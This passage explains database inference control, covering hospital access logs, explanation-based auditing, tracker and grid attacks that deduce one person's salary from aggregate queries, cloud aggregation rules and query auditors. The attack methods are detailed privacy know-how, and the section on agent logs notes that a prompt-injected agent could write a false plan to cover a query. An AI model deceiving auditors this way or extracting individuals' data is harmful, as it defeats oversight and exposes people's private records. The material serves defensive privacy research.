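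That is very few, given that between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff in two Norwegian surveys said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. The figures are not directly comparable, because the surveys counted people and the pilot counted record openings, but Hystad thinks the gap is large enough to investigate. Someone who looks up a neighbour on an ordinary working day may leave nothing unusual in the log.

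Logging changes behaviour, but sometimes for the worse. In one of the surveys, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least partly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading information they needed for their work. Logging also depends on staff using their own accounts. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found that staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords at two of the four hospital trusts it examined, and that the trusts did not systematically check what staff could access.

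Some American health systems use the same screen mainly to discourage snooping on colleagues who are also patients. In *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025), the American Medical Association recommends that these systems stop automatically restricting all employees' records and keep the screen only for employees who request it, because the extra step slows down the clinicians treating them.

### Finding the reason in other records

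A hospital can also look for the reason in data it already holds. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, start from the observation that most legitimate openings leave traces elsewhere in the database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. An opening counts as explained if a chain of records leads from the patient to the employee. Their method expresses each kind of chain as a query, called an explanation template. The template for appointments works like this:

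```sql
SELECT log.entry_id, appointments.date
FROM log JOIN appointments
  ON appointments.patient = log.patient
 AND appointments.doctor = log.employee;
```

The query returns every log entry in which the employee had an appointment with the patient. A longer chain might link Bob to Dr Mike through an appointment, and Dr Mike to Dr Dave through the paediatrics department, where both work. An appointment between Alice and some other doctor would not explain why Dr Dave opened her record, because the chain does not reach him.

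Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 employees accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. Four basic templates explained 90% of the accesses. Three of them were based on an appointment, a visit or a document that linked the employee to the patient. The fourth counted an access as explained if the employee had opened the same record before.

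The fourth template, repeat access, accounted for nearly all of the explained accesses. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of employee and patient, so roughly eight accesses in nine were repeats. The other three templates explained 11% of first accesses. Repeat access is also a weak explanation, because an employee who first opened a record out of curiosity would have an explanation for opening it again.

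The figure is low partly because hospitals book appointments with doctors, but nurses open the same records. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records, and counted an appointment with one member as an explanation for an access by another. With these groups, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week. They also added laboratory, medication and radiology orders and used software to search for more templates, after which they could explain about 73% of that day's first accesses.

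Looser explanations also fit more accesses that had no legitimate reason. Fabbri and LeFevre measured this by mixing the real log with an equal number of invented accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With the broadest groups smaller than the whole workforce, about 93% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. That fell to 66% after they added the extra orders. Real snooping is probably harder to detect than random pairs, because people tend to look up someone they know, who may well be a patient on their own ward.

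If 94% of accesses were explained, a log of this size would still contain around 270,000 unexplained accesses a week. Most are unlikely to be misuse. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, and the data did not record why each nurse had treated a patient. Some appointments also fell outside the period the data covered. The unexplained accesses may include snooping too, so Fabbri and LeFevre would let patients see the explanations and report any access that looks suspicious.

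Later researchers have tried other ways to find suspicious accesses. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data Exchange* (2026) describes a 2014 system by Menon and colleagues that compared each employee's accesses with those of similar employees. It could flag outliers, but it used data from a single site and ignored details such as the time of day. Its output was also less useful to a patient who wants to know why someone opened their record, because it flagged unusual accesses without explaining them.

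### Acting for a purpose

An appointment shows that a doctor had a reason to open a record, but not that everything the doctor read was for treatment. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an individual action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

They make this precise with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning. It consists of a set of situations, called states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The purpose determines the rewards. If the process eventually ends and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value of a state s under the best plan is

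V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Tschantz and colleagues modify the model to exclude redundant actions, and use it to decide whether a sequence of actions is for a purpose.

Suppose a doctor is choosing a drug for a patient. Choosing the right drug earns 100 points for the purpose of treatment, and opening any part of the record subtracts 1 point for the doctor's time. Without reading anything, she chooses correctly 80% of the time. Reading the allergy list raises this to 95%, but reading the patient's old psychiatric notes doesn't change her accuracy.

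| Actions in the log | Value for treatment |
|---|---|
| Prescribe | 80 |
| Read psychiatric notes, prescribe | 80 − 1 = 79 |
| Read allergy list, prescribe | 95 − 1 = 94 |
| Read both, prescribe | 95 − 2 = 93 |

The best plan is to read the allergy list and prescribe. If the log shows that the doctor also opened the psychiatric notes, the auditor can reject her claim that she read them for treatment. The rule about redundant actions matters if reading a document doesn't lower the score. Reading both documents would then score 95 points, the same as reading only the allergy list, and without the rule a best plan could include reading the psychiatric notes.

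Now suppose the log shows only that the doctor opened the allergy list and wrote a prescription. This is consistent with treatment, but it does not prove that she opened the list for that reason. The patient might be her neighbour, and she might have wanted to know whether he really has the nut allergy he talks about. She would still have had to prescribe something. To prove that she acted for treatment, an auditor would have to rule out every other purpose that would have led to the same actions, which is seldom possible.

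Even a refutation depends on how accurate the auditor's model is. If the psychiatric notes mention a medicine that reacts badly with the new drug, reading both documents might raise the doctor's success rate to 99%. That plan would be worth 97 points, making it the best plan, so opening the notes would serve the treatment. A doctor who skipped them would no longer be following the best plan, although she may only have been in a hurry. The model works best for people who plan well and whose knowledge the auditor can reconstruct.

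Under this definition, a query on the payroll table can count against an analyst's stated purpose even if a purpose label would allow it. Suppose an analyst claims to be writing the report on the pay gap between men and women. The best plan needs the total pay and the number of staff for each sex. A total for everyone except the cardiologist over 60 adds nothing, so running that query counts against the claim, even though the analyst may use the salary column for pay research. But if the analyst is working out how much the hospital will save when the cardiologist retires, the same query is essential.

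### What an agent's log can show

An agent can leave a much fuller record than a doctor who picks a reason from a list. The operator can log the user's request, the agent's written plan, every query and every result. An auditor could then check whether each query serves the plan. If an agent plans to compare women's and men's pay but then totals the pay of everyone except the cardiologist, the mismatch is easy to see.

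A match between plan and query is weaker evidence, because the same language model writes both and the plan need not give the true reason for the query. A prompt injection could make the agent write "estimate savings from retirements" before it runs the sums. Even without an attack, a plan may leave out something that influenced the model's choice of query. For an auditor, the plan is like the reason entered on the hospital's warning screen, only longer, and an agent can write plausible plans thousands of times a day.

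The assumption of good planning also fits agents poorly. OpenAI's data agent, for example, retries queries that fail, so an honest session may contain many queries that the best plan would leave out. An auditor who treats each of these queries as evidence of another purpose will constantly raise false alarms, but one who tolerates exploration may accept the extra payroll total as more exploration.

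Fabbri and LeFevre's approach has an advantage here because its evidence comes from outside the agent. A hospital could require each session to match a task that a manager has assigned in another system, provided the agent cannot create that task itself. Norway's standard addresses a similar danger with people by requiring reports that can show whether someone opened a record by entering a fictitious decision about care.

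The explanation templates are harder to transfer, because a hospital log names one employee and one patient in each entry, whereas a database log contains the text of queries. Fabbri and LeFevre note that it is not simple to work out from this text which records a query used. Knowing the records would not help much with the payroll sums anyway, because an assigned budget task would explain both sums.

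A person's salary can still be deduced from query answers when the record of purpose is complete and truthful. An auditor reviewing the manager's question about how much the senior cardiologist raises the men's average pay would find a real request, an honest plan and no redundant query, yet the answers would still reveal his salary. Detecting this requires a different kind of audit, which examines what the answers reveal in combination.

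## Minimum group sizes and the tracker attack

The oldest way to limit what people can deduce from query results is to restrict how many people a query can cover, regardless of its purpose. The hospital's rule of at least five records per result is a simple version, and the payroll subtraction got past it. In the 1970s, researchers studied a stricter version that also rejects queries covering very large groups, and found that a few additional, well-chosen queries defeat it too.

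### Refusing large groups as well as small ones

Suppose a table has n records and its administrator chooses a minimum k. Under the stricter rule, the database answers a query only if the group has at least k records and at most n − k. The upper limit protects the few people a very large group leaves out, such as the cardiologist in the payroll subtraction.

Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, a survey from 1983, classify this rule as "memoryless", because the database checks each query without keeping a record of earlier ones. With n = 100 and k = 10, the hospital's database answers queries about groups of 10 to 90 people:

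| Group | People | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists over 60 | 1 | Refused |
| All staff except the cardiologist over 60 | 99 | Refused |
| All staff | 100 | Refused |
| Women | 45 | 2,700k |
| Men | 55 | 3,520k |

The rule blocks both queries in the original subtraction without affecting the pay-gap report. It does not stop the manager's question on the men's average pay, because the agent subtracts two totals that cover 55 and 54 men, and both groups are within the limits.

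*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) traces this method to Jan Schlorer and calls it the individual tracker. The questioner splits a description that fits only one person into two parts, A and B. The total for everyone who fits A, minus the total for everyone who fits A but not B, is that person's value. In the manager's case, A is "man" and B is "cardiologist over 60". If either group is too small for the database to answer, the questioner can pad both with the same unrelated people.

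An individual tracker works for only one person, and an attacker must already know enough about that person to build it.

### One tracker for the whole table

Denning and colleagues removed both drawbacks with the general tracker. This is any description T that fits at least 2k and at most n − 2k records. A questioner can use the same T to find the total for any group C that is too small for the database to answer:

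SUM(C) = SUM(C or T) + SUM(C or not T) − SUM(T) − SUM(not T)

The formula works because everyone outside C cancels out. This table shows how often each person's pay enters the calculation:

| Person | C or T | C or not T | T | not T | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C and in T | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| In C, outside T | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Outside C, in T | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside both | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

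The limits on T ensure that the database answers all four queries. Both T and the rest of the table contain between 2k and n − 2k records. Since C has fewer than k, adding it to either group produces at most n − k records.

In the payroll table, with k = 10, a general tracker must fit between 20 and 80 people, so "woman" qualifies. If C is the cardiologist over 60, the four queries are:

| Query | People | Total pay |
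|---|---|---|
| C or T: the women and the cardiologist | 46 | 2,788k |
| C or not T: the men, who include the cardiologist | 55 | 3,520k |
| T: the women | 45 | 2,700k |
| not T: the men | 55 | 3,520k |

The result is 2,788 + 3,520 − 2,700 − 3,520 = 88k. The same formula with counts gives 46 + 55 − 45 − 55 = 1, which confirms that the description fits one person.

Because the cardiologist is a man, two of the four queries select the same people. If his sex is known, the agent needs only the totals for 46 and 45 people. The full formula also works when it isn't known whether he matches the tracker, and for a small group in which only some members match it.

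The agent can also recover the large totals. The women's and men's totals add up to 6,220k for all staff. Doubling that and subtracting the first two sums in the table gives 12,440 − 2,788 − 3,520 = 6,132k for the other 99. The agent then has both answers the database refused.

Denning and colleagues show that six queries are always enough to work out a refused answer. Two of them, the totals for T and for everyone else, can be reused for later targets. An agent that could uniquely describe each of 100 staff members could work out all their salaries in 102 queries. It would first query the total salary of the women and that of the men. It would then make one query per person, adding each man in turn to the group of women and each woman in turn to the group of men.

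### How common trackers are

Almost every varied table has a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that one exists whenever a table has at least 4k records that fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. For the payroll table with k = 10, 21 different ages among the staff would be enough. Real records often vary far more. In a medical database that Schlorer studied, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart. The variety that makes a table useful for research also exposes it to this attack.

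Finding a tracker is also easy. Schlorer calculated that if the values in each category are equally likely, more than 99% of the possible groups will often be trackers. Most ways of dividing 100 people in two leave at least 20 on each side, so a guess is likely to succeed. The 99% figure is theoretical, and Denning and colleagues knew of no definitive study of real databases. But an analyst who can see a payroll table's column names would hardly need to guess, since sex, grade and length of service all tend to split a workforce into large groups.

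### Raising the minimum

A general tracker can exist only if k is at most a quarter of n, so the hospital could rule them all out by raising k from 10 to 26. The database would then answer only for groups of 26 to 74 people. This would not protect the cardiologist, because the groups of 45 and 46 would both stay within the limits until k reached 46. At that point the database would refuse the totals for women and men, and the hospital would lose its pay-gap report. Even then, an agent could work out the salary from another pair of groups, such as 50 people without the cardiologist and the same 50 plus him.

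Denning and colleagues also describe a double tracker, which uses two groups, one inside the other. It works for k up to a third of n and takes at most seven queries. One of their examples is a college with 12 employees, where no general tracker exists when k = 4. Dodd is the college's only female professor of computer science. The four mathematicians have given $900 in political contributions, and those four and Dodd have given $950 in total, so Dodd gave $50. The full method uses two more queries, whose answers cancel out in this case.

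They considered restricting the descriptions that a query may use, but doubted that this would help, because a questioner can rebuild complicated groups by adding and subtracting simple ones. Dividing the table into fixed blocks works better. If every query must cover whole blocks, a questioner can't isolate any group smaller than a block. The hospital could put its women into four blocks and its men into five, each with at least 11 people, and still report the pay gap. But it couldn't then compare nurses with doctors, because the blocks would mix them. Having to choose every comparison in advance would make an agent less useful, since agents are most useful for questions that nobody planned.

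### Limiting how far queries overlap

All these attacks use pairs of groups with nearly the same members. An obvious remedy is to refuse a query if its group shares too many people with an earlier query's group.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, calculated how much protection this gives. In their model, every query adds up exactly k records. If there is no limit on how much queries can overlap, someone who knows one value needs only two queries to learn another. For example, an analyst could total her own salary with those of nine colleagues, then replace herself with the cardiologist and total again. The change in the total is the difference between his salary and hers, so she can calculate what he earns.

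Now suppose that no two queries may share more than r records, and that the questioner knows l values beforehand. To find one new value, the questioner needs at least this many queries:

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

The proof counts the values that have to cancel out. The first query adds up k of them. The questioner can leave at most l + 1 in the final result, namely the known values and the target. Each of the remaining k − (l + 1) must appear in at least one other query. Each of those queries can share only r records with the first, which gives the second term. Rounded up to whole queries, the bound works out as follows:

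| Group size k | Shared records allowed r | Values known l | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 2 |

A strict limit makes an attack take more queries but may not prevent it. Dobkin et al. give a method that needs 2k − 1 queries when r = 1 and the questioner knows nothing beforehand. For k = 10, that is 19 queries on a table of at least 91 records, so it would work on the payroll table. The agent arranges 90 of the cardiologist's colleagues in a grid of nine rows and ten columns. It asks for the total salary of each row, then of each column together with the cardiologist. No two of these 19 groups share more than one person. Added together, the column totals include each colleague's salary once and the cardiologist's ten times, while the row totals include only the colleagues' salaries, once each.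 Subtracting the sum of the row totals from the sum of the column totals leaves 880,000, ten times the cardiologist's salary.

None of the 19 queries looks more suspicious than the others, and Dobkin and colleagues took such methods as evidence that it is hard to tell whether a series of simple queries can expose a value. But the model allows queries on any ten people, and an agent that can filter only by columns such as sex and specialty might not be able to form the grid.

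For a small table, the limit can guarantee that sums reveal no one's pay. The same counting argument shows that an attack needs a minimum number of records as well as a minimum number of queries. If every group has exactly 14 people, no two groups share more than one person, and the questioner knows no salaries, an attack needs at least 105 records. The payroll table has only 100, so sums could not reveal anyone's pay. But the hospital also could not total the salaries of its 45 women, because every group must have exactly 14 people.

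### What an overlap limit costs honest users

Suppose the hospital chooses a looser rule that requires groups of at least 10 people and lets any two queries share at most 10. The pay-gap report works, because no one is in both the women's group and the men's. But the database must then refuse any group of more than 20 people, because at least 11 of them would be in one of the two groups it has already totalled. The hospital could not ask what it pays 30 nurses, and it could repeat the pay-gap report a year later only if most of the staff had left.

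Unlike a minimum group size, an overlap limit also requires the database to keep a record of the queries it has answered. Denning and Schlorer therefore classify overlap limits as a form of query auditing, where the database checks earlier queries before answering a new one.

Google has used a limit of this kind in Ads Data Hub, a service that lets advertisers analyse who saw their campaigns. According to Google's *Difference checks*, the service compares each new result with the customer's earlier results. If a campaign had 400 users in one report and 401 in the next, the service removes the campaign's row. If the totals of two reports are nearly the same, it can remove the whole second report. It compares individual users as well as the figures, so it can remove results for two different campaigns that reached mostly the same people. On the payroll table, such a check should catch the groups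 of 45 and 46.

Ordinary analysts trigger the checks too. Rerunning a report gives the service more past results to compare with the next one, and a small change in the underlying data can make a query that used to work fail. Google advises customers not to run several queries that end on the current day, and to vary dates or campaigns so that results overlap less.

Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* now describes difference checks as a "legacy alternative" to adding random noise and states that they often remove a significant and unpredictable amount of data. Difference checks also require about 50 users in each row of a result, compared with about 20 when the service adds noise.

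### Aggregation rules in today's cloud databases

Snowflake, Google BigQuery and AWS Clean Rooms all let a data owner set a minimum group size. None of these rules includes the upper limit of n − k, so by themselves they would allow the original payroll subtraction.

Snowflake merges groups that are too small into a remainder group. In a sample table of mountains with a minimum group size of three, the two in Vermont and the one in Massachusetts appear as one average with no state listed. When a query joins a protected table to another, Snowflake counts only the rows from the protected table, so an analyst cannot pad a group by matching one record several times. However, the policy generally does not restrict how a query filters the table. Snowflake warns about persistent attackers and advises data owners to review who has queried their data.

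The basic policy counts records, and one person may have several. If the payroll table had a row for each monthly payment, a query on five months of the cardiologist's pay alone could meet a minimum of five. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* describes an optional setting that counts distinct people or households instead.

BigQuery can require each row of a result to cover a minimum number of distinct people. Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* explains that the data owner names a column that identifies each person, and BigQuery omits any row that covers too few. The page's list of limitations doesn't mention that someone could subtract one permitted total from another. The page discusses the danger of repeated queries only for a separate rule that adds noise. Google Cloud's *Share sensitive data with data clean rooms* warns that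 the rules apply only to views, so an owner who shares a table directly gives the other party access to the raw data.

Leaving out a small group may not hide it. One of Denning and Schlorer's sample tables has a column that adds up to 38, and three of its four entries are 7, 27 and 3. Anyone who sees those figures can subtract the three entries from the total to find that the withheld entry is 1. A BigQuery user could do the same with a total and an incomplete breakdown. If several groups are missing, the subtraction gives only their combined figure.

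AWS has the most detailed restrictions of the three. According to AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds*, the owner can require between 2 and 100,000 distinct people for each row of a result. A minimum of 2 gives little protection, because either person in a pair can subtract their own salary from the total. The service refuses to output a maximum or minimum, since that would be one person's value. By default it also blocks calculations inside a sum, such as this example from the manual:

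```sql
SUM(CASE WHEN zip_code = '10001' THEN salary ELSE 0 END)
```

This query adds up the salaries in one postal area and counts everyone else's as zero. The group could contain thousands of people even if only one of them lived in that area.

AWS acknowledges that a minimum for each query does not stop differencing. It also exempts counts on a single table without grouping, so an analyst may be able to check directly that the hospital has one cardiologist over 60.

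An owner can make differencing harder by limiting which columns a query may compare with a fixed value, as AWS's *Comparison controls* describes. If the hospital allowed such comparisons only for sex, the database would reject the payroll query that excludes cardiologists over 60, but analysts would also lose every other filter on specialty or age. The controls always allow some comparisons, including those with true and false, on the grounds that a user can't vary these values to target somebody. That assumption fails if a column is true for only one person. If the payroll table had a column marking the head of cardiology, an analyst could total the pay of everyone for whom it is false and subtract that from the total for all staff to get the head's pay.

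AWS recommends two further controls against differencing on a large scale. The first is a "data access budget" (AWS, 2025), which caps the total number of times a table can be analysed. The owner can set it per day, week or month, or for the table's lifetime. A cap of 50 queries would stop an agent from working out all 100 salaries, which takes 102 queries, but the agent could still work out the cardiologist's salary, which takes two. The second control is differential privacy, which adds random noise to query results. AWS doesn't currently support it together with minimum group sizes or comparison controls, so the hospital would have to choose between differential privacy and those controls.

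## Auditing the history of queries

Unlike a minimum group size, query auditing can stop the tracker. A program called an auditor stores the queries the database has answered and tests each new one against them. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* distinguishes online auditing, which decides whether to answer a query, from offline auditing, which examines past queries and detects a disclosure only after it has happened.

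### Finding the combination that isolates one person

In *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982) wanted to ensure that no sequence of queries would reveal protected information about an individual. Their auditor for sums, Audit Expert, keeps a matrix with a column for each person in the database and a row for each answered query. Each row has a 1 for every person included in the sum and a 0 for everyone else.

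Anyone who has the answers can add them, subtract them or multiply them by a constant. Doing the same to the rows shows whose pay contributes to the result. If some combination of rows has a single nonzero entry, the answers disclose the pay of the person that entry represents. The auditor refuses any query that would make such a combination possible.

Suppose the agent sends the tracker's four queries to the payroll table in the order of the formula. The queries treat all 45 women alike and all 54 other men alike, so three columns are enough to show the calculation:

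| Query | Each woman | Cardiologist over 60 | Each other man | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and the cardiologist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2,788k |
| Men | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,520k |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| Men again | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,520k |

Subtracting the third row from the first would leave a 1 for the cardiologist and a 0 for everyone else, so the auditor refuses the third query. The fourth query repeats the second, so it gives the agent nothing new.

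The same test refuses the second query of the original subtraction and the manager's question about the men's average pay. It also stops the grid of 19 queries that gets past a strict limit on overlaps. The auditor answers any 18 of those queries and refuses the remaining one.

Some dangerous combinations are hard to spot by eye. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a survey from 1989, give an example with five people and four sums:

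x₁ + x₂ = d₁
x₃ + x₄ = d₂
x₁ + x₃ + x₅ = d₃
x₂ + x₄ + x₅ = d₄

Adding the last two sums and subtracting the first two leaves twice the fifth person's value. Adam and Wortmann note that the attacker must know exactly who is in each group. They think this is rare, but an agent that can also read the staff directory may well know.

The test takes time proportional to the square of the number of records, which is about 10,000 steps for the payroll table but a trillion for a table of a million people. It is much faster if every query covers an unbroken range in a single ordering, such as everyone aged 30 to 45. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* found that Audit Expert could also handle large databases in a static mode. An agent writes its queries as it goes, so it needs the slower version that checks queries as they arrive.

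### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor that checks the true answer before deciding whether to release it can leak information by refusing. Suppose three employees, a, b and c, took different numbers of sick days last year, and the database has already revealed that the highest number is 9. The asker now requests the higher of a's and b's numbers.

If c took 9 days, the true answer is below 9 and would show that c had the highest number, so the auditor refuses. If a or b took 9 days, the true answer is 9. That doesn't show which of them it was, so the auditor answers. The asker can therefore infer from a refusal that c took 9 days.

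*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that this is why a sound offline auditing method may be unsafe online. In another of its examples, the database answers that three values add up to 15 and then refuses to give the largest. The largest can't be less than 5. If it were more than 5, several sets of values would still fit, and the auditor would have answered. So all three values are 5.

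They also described a systematic attack that uses refusals. The attacker divides the table into groups of four and asks for the highest value in each group, then for the highest among the first three people. A refusal reveals the fourth person's value. If the database answers, the attacker asks about the first two people, and a refusal reveals the third person's value. If all the values differ, the attack reveals one value in half the groups on average, or an eighth of the table. On the payroll table, that would be 12 or 13 salaries.

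### Deciding without the true answer

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is to restrict what the auditor may use. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to answer a new query using only that query, the earlier queries and their answers, and any general assumptions about the data that the asker is presumed to know. It cannot use the new query's true answer or anything else in the protected data.

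Under this rule, the asker could predict every refusal by running the auditor's program themselves, so a refusal adds nothing to what they know.

In the sick-leave example, a simulatable auditor checks every answer consistent with the earlier one. The higher of a and b could be 9, which would be harmless to reveal, or less than 9, which would expose c. Because one possible answer is dangerous, the auditor refuses regardless of the true answer. It therefore refuses even when a took the 9 days and answering would do no harm.

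For questions about the highest value, only the position of the new answer relative to the earlier ones matters, so the auditor doesn't have to try every possible number. If the earlier answers were 9 and 12, there are five cases: below 9, exactly 9, between 9 and 12, exactly 12, and above 12.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu's auditor for sums was already simulatable, because it uses only the membership of each group, not the totals. However, the groups must not depend on the protected data. If the hospital let an agent total the pay of everyone who earns more than 87k, the auditor would have to read the salaries to write the row, and its refusals could again leak information about them. The hospital would have to forbid filters on the salary column.

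*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal reveals and adds it to the information the asker is known to have before deciding whether to answer the next query. The method handles sums, highest and lowest values and other statistics together, but it requires the auditor to solve a series of optimisation problems.

### Limiting good guesses

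The rules so far protect only exact values. Suppose nobody at the hospital earns more than 200k, and two colleagues together earn 398k. The sum auditor would release that total because it doesn't determine either salary exactly, yet it shows that each earns at least 198k.

The rule can also be too strict. If an agent asks how many people in a group belong to a union, the answer might be "all of them", which would expose everyone in the group. An auditor that refuses whenever some possible answer exposes somebody would therefore refuse even the first such question.

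Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic version, which limits how much the answers may change an asker's beliefs. It starts from an assumed probability distribution for the data. For each person, and each range of values that was reasonably likely beforehand, the answers are safe if

1/(1 + λ) ≤ P(value in range | answers) / P(value in range) ≤ 1 + λ

λ limits how much the probability that a person's salary falls in a given range may change. With λ = 0.5, a probability that started at 10% must stay between 6.7% and 15%. The auditor counts as private if, over T queries, no attacker has more than a δ probability of breaking this limit for anyone.

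To decide whether to answer a new query, the auditor generates many hypothetical tables that fit the earlier answers. It computes the query's answer on each table and checks whether releasing that answer would break the limit. If it would for more than a small share of the tables, the auditor refuses the query. The auditor remains simulatable because it never uses the real answer to the new query when making this decision.

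Suppose the auditor assumes that every salary between 0 and 200k is equally likely. A total of 100k for two people would rule out any salary above 100k for either of them, and most other totals would also rule out a wide range. The auditor would therefore refuse sums over pairs. The total for 45 women would usually change the probabilities for each woman only slightly. Once that total had been given, a second total that added the cardiologist to the group would reveal his exact pay in every imaginary table, so the auditor would refuse the second query.

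For sums, Kenthapadi and colleagues' method works with a family of distributions that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution used here, and it treats people's values as independent. Real salaries fit these assumptions poorly, because a few people often earn far more than the rest and a pay scale links the salaries of everyone on the same grade. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the assumed distribution matches what the asker believes.

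### Why yes/no data is harder

The row test can miss exact disclosures if every value is either 0 or 1. Suppose an agent asks how many union members there are in three small groups:

- Alice and Ben: 1
- Alice and Carla: 1
- Ben, Carla and Dev: 2

If Alice were a member, Ben and Carla would not be, and the third count could be at most 1. So Alice is not a member, Ben and Carla are, and Dev is not. No combination of the three rows isolates anybody, but the counts still reveal all four people's membership because each person's value must be 0 or 1.

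*Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2000) proves that checking for such disclosures is coNP-complete in general, so no method can be fast on every set of queries unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper gives a fast method for ranges of a single ordered attribute, such as age, but proves that the problem is hard for ranges of two, such as age and length of service. It also gives a fast approximate method that is safe but may refuse more queries than necessary.

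Krokhin (2008) describes a broader result for columns with any finite set of values. It identifies every kind of statistical query that can be checked quickly, and shows that checking any other kind is coNP-complete if a conjecture about constraint problems holds. These results concern the worst case, so an auditor may still check many ordinary query histories quickly, but a hospital could not promise its analysts a prompt decision on every query.

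### How quickly useful queries run out

On the payroll table, the sum auditor can answer at most 99 independent queries, meaning queries where none follows from the others. A hundredth would determine every salary. A theorem that Paul Erdős proved in 1945 implies that the auditor can answer queries about no more than about 8% of the groups that can be formed from the 100 people, whatever order the queries come in.

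Larger tables permit more independent queries. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that sum auditing would not refuse queries often on large databases. But an agent that breaks down one small department by grade, age and sex can run out of safe queries about that department even when most of the table has not been queried.

The order of queries determines which ones the auditor refuses. In the table of tracker queries, the auditor refuses the women's total, which is half of the hospital's pay-gap report, because someone had already asked about the women and the cardiologist together. If the query for the women's total had come first, the auditor would have refused the other query instead. Chin and Ozsoyoglu also showed that it is computationally hard to choose refusals so that the auditor releases as much harmless information as possible.

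Changes to the data cause more refusals. Suppose a nurse joins the hospital and total pay rises from 6,220k to 6,261k. Anyone who sees both totals learns that the nurse earns 41k, so the auditor must refuse the new total. If two people join, the totals reveal only their combined pay. Adam and Wortmann report that, for databases divided into fixed blocks, Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed delaying additions and deletions until at least two are waiting in the same block. The figures would be out of date in the meantime.

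A pay rise can make new queries safe, because an analyst can infer less about the new salaries from old totals. But if everyone receives the same 3% rise, the analyst can raise the old figures by 3%, so the auditor has to treat the old and new salaries as the same information.

People also know things they didn't learn from queries. An analyst could ask for the total of her own salary and the cardiologist's, pass the row test, and subtract her own to find the cardiologist's. The hospital can prevent this by entering her salary in the history as something she already knows, but it can't enter everything her colleagues have told her. Adam and Wortmann rate auditing as weak against outside knowledge, partly because it releases figures for very small groups. A minimum group size would at least prevent the release of those figures.

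### Reviewing queries afterwards

An organisation that can't accept so many refusals might answer every query and look for disclosures later. *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) describes a system for this. In the paper's example, Alice has a blood test at a company called Healthco and then starts receiving advertisements for a diabetes test. She wants to know whether Healthco disclosed her result.

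The system logs the text of each query with its time, user, purpose and recipient. It also records every change to the tables, so that it can reconstruct what a past query would have found. An investigator describes the data in question in a form close to SQL. For the cardiologist's salary, the description would be:

```sql
AUDIT salary
FROM payroll
WHERE specialty = 'cardiology' AND age > 60
```

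The system then looks for queries that used the salary column and for which the cardiologist's row was "indispensable". For an ordinary query, a row is indispensable if removing it would change the result. A sum or average counts as using every row that goes into it, even if removing one person's row would leave the average unchanged because their salary equals it. The investigator can exclude permitted combinations of purpose and recipient.

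This adds little overhead for an agent that mainly reads data, because a read query requires only a log entry. Changes add more overhead; in tests on a table of 100,000 suppliers, updating a single row took about three times as long with the extra records as without them.

The system would give a misleading result for the payroll subtraction. It would flag every total that includes the cardiologist, such as the one for all 100 staff, but not the total for the other 99, because his row isn't used to compute it. Agrawal and colleagues explicitly limit their method to what a single query reveals on its own.

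Fernández Anta, Milani and colleagues (2025) point out a similar gap in research on shared data registers, which are basic storage that several programs use at once. An earlier definition of auditing was based on the values that read operations return, so it missed readers who learn a value without explicitly reading it.

The hospital could instead run Chin and Ozsoyoglu's row test over the whole log. This would find the pair, and since an offline audit refuses no queries, it could not leak information through refusals. However, the analyst would already know the salary.

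### The Chinese Wall rule

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a simpler way of using history, modelled on rules for financial analysts. An analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor.

The rule groups files by company, and companies by line of business. Suppose the system holds files on a bank and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any of them. Once she has opened one oil company's files, the system bars her from the other's, but she can still open the bank's. To enforce this, the system needs only a table of who has opened which files.

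A second rule stops analysts from passing information through shared files. Suppose one analyst works for Oil Company A and Bank A, and another for Oil Company B and Bank A. The first could copy Oil Company A's data into the bank's files for the second to read. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone who can read one company's confidential data to write to another company's files.

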